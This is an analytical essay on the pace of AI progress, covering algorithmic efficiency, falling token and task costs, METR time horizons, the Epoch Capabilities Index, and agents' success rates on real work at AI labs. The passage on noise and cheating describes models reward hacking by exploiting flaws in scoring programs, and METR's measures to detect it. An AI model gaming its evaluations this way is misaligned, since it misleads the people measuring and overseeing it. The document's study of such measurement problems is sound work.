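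The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper estimates how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a range of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, MIRI drew a trend line through the models that had reached that score with the least training compute so far. Compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold in an average that gave more weight to the lines MIRI trusted most.

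Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and can train its model on answers written by the leader's model, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capability with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute spent on the original.

MIRI's lines also pass through only two to eight models each. One line fell 30,000-fold a year, partly because it began with Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Critics of MIRI's full post suspected that such outliers drove the whole result, but without Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama model, the average was still 44-fold and the median 16-fold. MIRI's overall judgement is about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

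| Source | Performance held fixed | Gain in one year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year doubling, for comparison | – | 1.4 times | – |
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7 times | none given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction of the next piece of text | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 6.3 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
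| MIRI | Score on ten benchmarks, for followers | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times |

The central estimates are all faster than a doubling every two years, but the recent ranges are too wide to support a figure much more precise than "several times a year." Even that may somewhat overstate the newest models' progress, since developers increasingly train for the benchmarks that researchers use to compare them.

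### Effective compute and the objection from scale

Better algorithms multiply the effect of growth in training compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and a year later uses 5 × 10^25, in line with the trend of fivefold annual growth since 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient over that year, the second model is as good as one trained with the old methods on 15 × 10^25 FLOP. Researchers call this larger number effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it doubles about every three months.

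Hernandez and Brown made the same calculation for the largest training runs of 2012 to 2018, multiplying OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get 7.5 million. For 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues (2024) multiplied a millionfold growth in compute by a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms to get 22 billion. They reached the 22,000 by extending the eight-month halving over nine years, but had not seen an efficiency gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also warned that some improvements might bring little benefit to small models.

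Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed later improvements from a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most single improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The combined reduction at small scale was under 100-fold, even after they added published estimates for improvements they had not tested.

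They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks they replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at an easy score to 29-fold at a harder one and, by their estimate, 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, it was 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text contributed a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale, and everything else together contributed about 2.6. Multiplying 352, 3.7 and 2.6 gives roughly 3,400, which is closer to the earlier estimate of 22,000 but still well below it.

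By this account, the two factors in effective compute aren't independent. Part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms comes from one idea, the transformer, whose benefits increase as training runs grow. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about a decade of algorithmic progress gives a gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's Law over ten years. Small developers may therefore get much smaller gains from new algorithms than the headline figures, and progress in algorithms could slow if the largest training runs stopped growing.

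The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on the baseline model. Some recent transformers use only part of their network for each piece of text, which makes them about twice as efficient as ordinary ones at any size. If developers train ever larger models of this kind without inventing anything else, their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer.

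The experiments behind this argument used tiny models, with at most about 29 million adjustable numbers, and the results for 2023 are extrapolated across a roughly 100,000-fold increase in scale. The study also stops at the methods of 2023 and leaves out the training that produced reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that models have kept improving recently without much growth in training compute, which scale cannot explain, and thinks better training data is the more likely cause. It seems reasonable to treat the 15-fold example as a description of years in which both factors grew quickly, and to expect less than a threefold gain (15/5) from algorithms at a developer whose compute stays small.

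### The price of a token and the price of a task

Training costs matter little to a firm that only uses AI. It pays a provider for each token it sends and each token the model writes. A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The fairest way to track these prices is again to fix a level of capability and record the price of the cheapest model that reaches it.

Measured this way, prices have fallen extremely fast. Epoch AI found yearly declines of 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold at three different levels of capability. MIRI's full post cites these figures and reports its own declines, which ranged from about 3-fold a year at the lowest score to nearly 1,000-fold at a middling one, with a median of 37-fold. The steepest decline was measured over less than eleven months, from September 2024 to August 2025, so nobody has seen a price fall 1,000-fold at that level.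 Prices reflect cheaper chips and competition between providers as well as better algorithms.

But a firm wants a finished answer, and models vary enormously in how many tokens they use to produce one. Reasoning models use far more, and the customer usually pays for the intermediate steps too.

An answer can become more expensive even as the price per token falls. Suppose that an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 500 tokens to answer a question, so the answer costs half a cent. If a newer reasoning model costs $1 per million tokens but uses 20,000, its answer costs two cents, or four times as much. MIRI gives a real example from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the much larger Qwen2.5-72B and needed about a tenth of the training compute, but it costs more to use because it generates many more tokens at a similar price per token.

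*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, measures the cost of running a whole benchmark, which takes the number of tokens into account. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, much less than many token prices did. To isolate the gains from algorithms, the researchers looked only at models that anyone can download, which reduces the effect of competition on prices, and removed the gains from cheaper hardware. That left about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, notes that this is close to the 2024 estimate and to a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

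Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues measured this on three benchmarks of graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software. They give an example of how running costs can rise while token prices fall. If the price of a token falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many tokens, the best result costs 10 times as much.

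A model that costs more per attempt can cost less per correct answer. If the half-cent answer above is right 10% of the time and the two-cent answer 80% of the time, a correct answer costs an average of 5 cents from the old model and 2.5 cents from the new one. This assumes that retries are as likely to succeed as first attempts and that checking answers is free. When a doctor or a lawyer has to check each answer, the checking costs far more than the tokens, so the success rate matters more than either model's price.

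### Buying last year's capability

The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, so a firm satisfied with what the best model could do a year ago would now pay 10 to 20 cents for work that cost a dollar then. The firm usually gets this saving by switching to a newer, smaller model. It then has to check the new model on its own work, because two models with the same benchmark score can make different mistakes.

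Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead as others catch up with their earlier work. A firm that buys last year's capability benefits from the access effect, and several suppliers will probably be able to offer that capability.

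How much the firm loses by staying a year behind depends on the task. On some tasks, models reach a point where further improvement hardly helps. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would be of little use to a bank that processes cheques. A chatbot that tells customers how to replace a lost card may soon reach that point too. There may be no such limit in direct competition. Pilz, Heim and Brown name trading and law as fields where even a slightly better model could bring a disproportionate reward. A trading firm whose rivals use the newest models might have to pay the rising price of those models, while running its customer service on a model that costs less every year.

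## How fast are AI systems improving on tests?

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure what a model can do, but an ordinary benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress. Ho and colleagues (2025) explain that a benchmark separates two models only while both are in the middle of its range. Bad and terrible models both score 0%, while good and excellent models both score 100%. Models pass through the middle so quickly that no single benchmark can show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

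Two measures avoid this problem. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long skilled people take to do the task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the method in March 2025.

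METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. In the first study, these professionals earned extra for speed or success and had to stop after eight hours, according to a review of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of the task. For two people, that is the square root of the product of their times, so if one takes one hour and the other four, the task counts as two hours long. The ordinary average, two and a half hours, would give the slower person more weight.

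The model then attempts the same tasks, with tools for writing and running code. Each model makes six separate attempts per task, or about a thousand in total, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models. Every task is self-contained and has a clear success criterion that a program can check.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. It is easiest to write in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

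odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*b*

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* describes how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are 1, or a 50% chance.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of four task lengths. It succeeds 19 times on 15-minute tasks, 16 times on one-hour tasks, 10 times on four-hour tasks and 4 times on 16-hour tasks. A curve with *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 1 fits these results almost exactly, predicting success rates of 94%, 80%, 50% and 20%. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore four hours, and its 80% time horizon is one hour.

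The same curve gives a 99% time horizon of less than two and a half minutes. A hospital would probably care more about that than the four-hour figure, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

If the next model has a 50% horizon of eight hours, up from four, and the same steepness, the success rate rises from 50% to 67% on four-hour tasks and from 20% to 33% on 16-hour tasks. Both success rates less than double, although the horizon doubles.

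The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between them. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included the model's then estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

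### From seven months to less than four

In 2025 the best models completed almost every task that took people less than four minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks it completes half the time. This rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months.

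METR expected that, if the trend continued, in under five years models would complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks. It pointed out that even a large error in the horizons would move such dates only a little. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the true trend would trail the measured one by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR remeasured 14 models and kept the old estimates for models released before 2023.

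| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, enlarged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 196 days (3.6 times a year) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6 times a year) | 131 days (6.9 times a year) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10 times a year) | 89 days (17 times a year) |

The doubling time is shorter when the trend starts later, so progress has probably sped up. But it is also shorter on the enlarged task set than on the old one, which is an effect of measurement. On the enlarged set, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, making the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in their spread of difficulty, and regards the new set as better overall.

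The horizon rose greatly on both sets. On the enlarged one, it went from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is a 91-fold increase in 32 months. Doubling every two years would have given a factor of about 2.5.

METR replaced these tasks on 20 November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Models did worse than people on the tasks that call for judgment.

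Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

These are press figures for a new set of tasks, so they deserve some caution, but they fit the earlier measurements. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 7.5-fold between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is a doubling about every 3.6 months, which is longer than the 89 days in the table but matches the 109 days measured on the old tasks for models since 2024. The longer doubling time is not good evidence of a slowdown, because a change of tasks has already shifted the result by that much.

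### Noise, missing human times and cheating

The trend is more certain than the horizon of any one model. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability.

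The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is much flatter than the one in the invented example, which makes matters worse. METR first estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first figure is nearly 11 times the second, compared with four times in the invented example, which implies a value of *b* of about 0.58. On such a flat curve, a small difference in success corresponds to a large difference in task length. If the model had succeeded on 60% of the tasks at its horizon instead of 50%, with the same improvement in its odds at every other length, its horizon would have doubled.

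In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR has never tried to cover every model, and at the time it had not published horizons for some recent ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The data on how long the tasks take people is also limited. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the enlarged set and relied on estimates for the other 26. The people it timed were unfamiliar with the work, like a new employee or a freelancer on the first day, so METR believes its task lengths overstate the time an expert in the middle of a project would need.

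In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, redid the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task looks longer once the people who gave up are included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

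An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves any forecast date by about four months. The slope would change if the error grew with the length of the task. This could have happened if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, whose times would be shorter than an ordinary professional's. The newest models would then look worse than they are, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

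Models also sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program to get a task marked as solved, which researchers call reward hacking. An undetected cheat counts as a success and lengthens the horizon. METR searches the runs for signs of cheating by hand, with language models and with keywords. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. For the enlarged task set, METR also removed 15 tasks and changed 53, some of them because they were easy to cheat on.

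### One scale for many benchmarks

The ECI uses nearly the same curve as the time horizon but needs no human times. Epoch AI spells out the arithmetic for a companion index of mathematics benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The chance that a model answers a question correctly follows this rule:

odds of success = e^(*a* × (ability − difficulty))

The number *a* describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. METR's curve takes this form if the model's ability is the logarithm of its horizon and the task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time people need. METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI estimates abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit a large table of results.

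This makes it possible to compare two models that never had a useful test in common. For example, an easy benchmark and a hard one might both have *a* = 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 5% on the hard one. Odds of 19 to 1 correspond to a gap of about 2.9 units, so the newer model's ability is 2.9 units above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 2.9 below that of the hard one. If the newest model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its ability is about 5.9 units above the old model's. The old model would score about 0.3% on the hard benchmark and the newest 99.7% on the easy one, so neither benchmark alone could have measured the gap.

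The comparison works only if the benchmarks test roughly the same ability. A model that is good at mathematics and bad at law has no single position on the scale, and its score depends on how many benchmarks of each kind are included.

Epoch AI rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two values are a convention, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more ability than a score of 130, and doubling the score would not mean doubling the ability.

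Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index, according to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

The two measures roughly agree. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a doubling every 3.7 months. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured, and Naam argues that both measures badly overstate what models can do in real work.

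### A steeper trend or a single jump?

A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, so a good fit alone does not prove acceleration. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves by how well they predicted results that had not been used to fit them. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models.

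For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to the results up to June 2024 and measured how far it missed the scores of the next six months. They then added the next result and repeated the fit and the test until the data ran out. They did the same for METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, the index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs. They also prepared the data in four different ways, for example by counting only models that set a new record, and their main conclusions did not change.

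On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well on some measures, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact rate.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, where a single straight line fit the results best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit a working program and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis might have missed a real change.

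The three measures that sped up are not independent evidence, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because it needs a score for every attempt. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are hard to check. Much of the advice that doctors and lawyers give is hard to check.

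A one-time jump in scores has very different consequences from a steeper slope. If a developer's models gain 15 points a year, a single jump of eight points puts them about six months ahead of the old trend and leaves them there, while a slope 1.9 times as steep puts them another 13.5 points ahead every year. The two are easy to confuse in a short series because a straight line fitted across a jump is steeper than the trend on either side of it. This may partly explain why METR's doubling time for models since 2024 is so short, as reasoning models arrived in the middle of that period.

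The newest evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 with access to internal data and published its report on 5 November. Progress on Anthropic's own capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

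The AI commentator Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in performance with Claude Mythos and otherwise the old rate of improvement. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well. So the slope probably became steeper, but perhaps by less than 1.9 times.

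Anthropic is also only one developer, and Naam points out that much of its gain came from catching up with the leaders. OpenAI gained 16.4 points a year, only 17% more than Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the best models from all developers, and the two figures come from different versions of the index. There is strong evidence for a faster trend since 2024, but much weaker evidence that the best models sped up again in 2026.

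### How quickly a hard test fills up

METR's own set of tasks shows how quickly a difficult benchmark now becomes too easy. METR more than doubled the number of long tasks in the set at the end of January 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved almost everything in it. The warning about horizons above 16 hours followed in May, and a new set of tasks in November.

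When METR changed its tasks in January, it also switched from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. In METR's comparison of the two on the old tasks, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, while that of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. Random variation between runs may explain much of these differences, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. A long trend line therefore combines results from different tasks, software and ways of prompting a model.

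Researchers face the same problem with tests on which models must answer without reasoning step by step. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* covers 37 such benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% or more on ten of them, compared with four for the earlier GPT-5.5. With so many scores near the maximum, the usual curve no longer fit well, so the researchers added ten hypothetical benchmarks with longer tasks to get even a rough estimate of the model's time horizon. That estimate depends partly on what they assumed about the added benchmarks.

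Researchers can write harder tests, but doing so gets more expensive each time. In 2024 many academics were shocked that a benchmark of graduate-level science questions had cost about $100,000, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another forum post. Measuring time horizons is especially expensive because METR has to pay people for as long as the tasks last. If a skilled programmer costs $100 an hour, timing three people on each of 30 one-hour tasks costs $9,000, and timing them on 30 tasks of 40 hours costs $360,000. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the cost of timing people on tasks at the limit of the best models grows about tenfold a year.

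## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Unlike most office work, the tasks in METR's tests are self-contained, and a program can score the result. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published records of how often their AI agents finish the work employees give them. The success rates are far lower than test results suggest.

### What agents finish inside AI companies

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether an agent succeeded at each task, and grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. It left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

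In a November follow-up, the success rate of agents working without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is fast progress, but a model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, roughly what the press reports for GPT-6 Astra, should succeed on 82% to 93% of three-hour tasks, depending on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

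Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. The figures below come from three accounts of the November report: TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Work that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents | Success rate |
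|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Some of the low rates are for writing software, which is what models do best on tests. The rates may vary partly because some tasks take longer than others. Answering a technical question, for example, usually takes less time than building a new training environment.

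In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam turned such records into time horizons and compared them with the horizons implied by the models' ECI scores. At 80% success, he puts the horizon on internal work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The ECI scores imply horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, 41 times as long.

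The 16-minute figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour, because some tasks are ambiguous or impossible and the tools agents rely on sometimes break. If one task in ten is impossible as stated, an agent that finishes 46% of all tasks finishes 51% of the possible ones. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and says the adjustment hardly affects his conclusions. He mentions no such adjustment for Google, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

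Part of the gap is a difference in how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who have never seen the project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows it could be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as ten hours might therefore take an insider one hour. If OpenAI's estimates are based on insiders' times, this could explain a factor of ten in the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of only about 3.3 for agents being worse at real work than at tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the factor of ten applies.

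### Why tests favour the work that models do best

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, which is easy to get in programming because a computer can run each program against a set of checks. Judging a new research direction may take months, and two experts may still disagree about whether it worked. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl likewise found the most striking gains where answers are easy to verify. They also warned that developers sometimes tune models for benchmarks in ways that do not carry over smoothly to real applications.

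Like training, a benchmark needs automatic scoring, because paying experts to grade every attempt by every model would cost too much. The tasks that are easiest to train on are therefore also the easiest to test, so a benchmark mostly covers the parts of a job where training has worked best.

Test tasks also come with instructions already worked out. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of METR's longer tasks, writing a program that processes payments and avoids duplicates when payments arrive from different time zones in different currencies. People took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. A specification of about 3,000 words sets out the rules for matching payments. In a company, an engineer would have to collect those rules from colleagues and old documents, and some of them would probably contradict each other. METR's task length doesn't include that work, and the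 model doesn't have to do it.

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The summary also quotes METR as rating newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on the same kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

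These two statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet METR's standard without being good enough to use. METR's own rating is the better guide. It shows real improvement within a year, but nobody can convert it into a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks like these will remain difficult to establish.

### From finished tasks to results

A project may not move much faster even when agents finish more of its tasks. If a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and agents make that part ten times as fast, the week's work takes 60% + 4% = 64% of the time it took before, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as productive. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. It also says computing power is a limit and does not expect overall progress to keep pace with measures such as the amount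 of code written.

The November figures fit this description. Infobae reports that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. But since August 2025, OpenAI's models have gained capability only slightly faster than Epoch AI's trend for the best models. This is weak support because the period began nine months before May 2026, so it could hide a recent speed-up.

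Checking does not automatically speed up as AI improves, even in mathematics, where errors are easier to find than in most fields. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an unreleased model, many with formal proofs that a computer can verify. The Rundown AI found in the revision history that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. The withdrawals followed a sign error that undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

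Anthropic may be a counterexample. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez relays METR's best guess that about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress comes from using its own AI in research. If that is right, the models are already very useful in real work. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up, though METR ruled out computing power as the main cause. Outsiders can't determine how much the AI contributed, because Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence and much of what it withheld has several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

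OpenAI's researchers find their agents valuable. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a larger survey, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. These are opinions about their employer's own tool, and nobody had to act on them. Still, it would be odd to prefer a tool that fails more than half the time on half-day tasks unless its failures were easy to spot.

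### Objections to the time horizon itself

Some critics think METR's measure itself is flawed. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, starts from differences between the tests and real work that METR had listed. In the tests, a single mistake seldom ruins the result, other people and agents do not interfere, and resources such as money or computing time are rarely scarce. METR also scored its tasks for "messiness", and in the original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The 30% figure is out of date, since almost all of those tasks are too easy to test the models of 2026, but newer models' success on tidy tasks does not answer the objection about messy ones.

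Witkin also objects to the times METR recorded for humans. The data behind the original chart included 286 successful attempts on 97 of the tasks, or about three per task, by people whom METR found mainly through its employees' professional networks. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, which rewarded slow work, but it also paid a bonus for success and another for the fastest person. By Witkin's description, someone on $100 an hour who finished a task first in three hours, when the average was four, would earn $900. Someone who took five hours would earn $700, so working slowly paid off only for people who did not expect to be the fastest.

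If hourly pay did lengthen the human times, it lengthened every horizon by a similar factor and did not change the doubling time. Leaked answers could distort the trend more. By Witkin's count, about a third of the task families he could identify had solutions on the public internet, which models might have seen in training. If newer models have memorised more of these solutions than older ones, the measured trend is steeper than the real improvement. METR has since added new tasks and changed or removed many old ones, which should reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

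In May 2026, when METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that 50% success says nothing about reliability. Naam reads the model's 80% horizon off METR's chart as about four hours. Whether 50% is good enough depends on the cost of checking. Suppose that a person always checks the agent's work and does the task by hand when it has failed. With a success rate *p*, the agent saves time if

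*p* > time to check / time to do the task by hand

An agent that succeeds half the time is worth using on a four-hour task if checking its work takes less than two hours. A programmer can often check in minutes by running the code. A lawyer who has to read every case cited in a memo may need most of the time it would take to write the memo. If no one checks the work, the agent has to succeed as often as the person it replaces.

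METR has conceded much of this. In 2025 it wrote that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how the trend corresponds to real-world impact. Its main defence is that the trend holds despite large errors in the individual horizons. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox points to a reply by one of the original researchers, who maintains that the central findings withstand the criticism.

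Other critics think the horizons are too short. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that METR does not test models inside the products that programmers use, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These products manage files, tools and long sessions for the model, and according to the post, they brought much of the practical improvement in 2025.

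### A delay or a slower trend?

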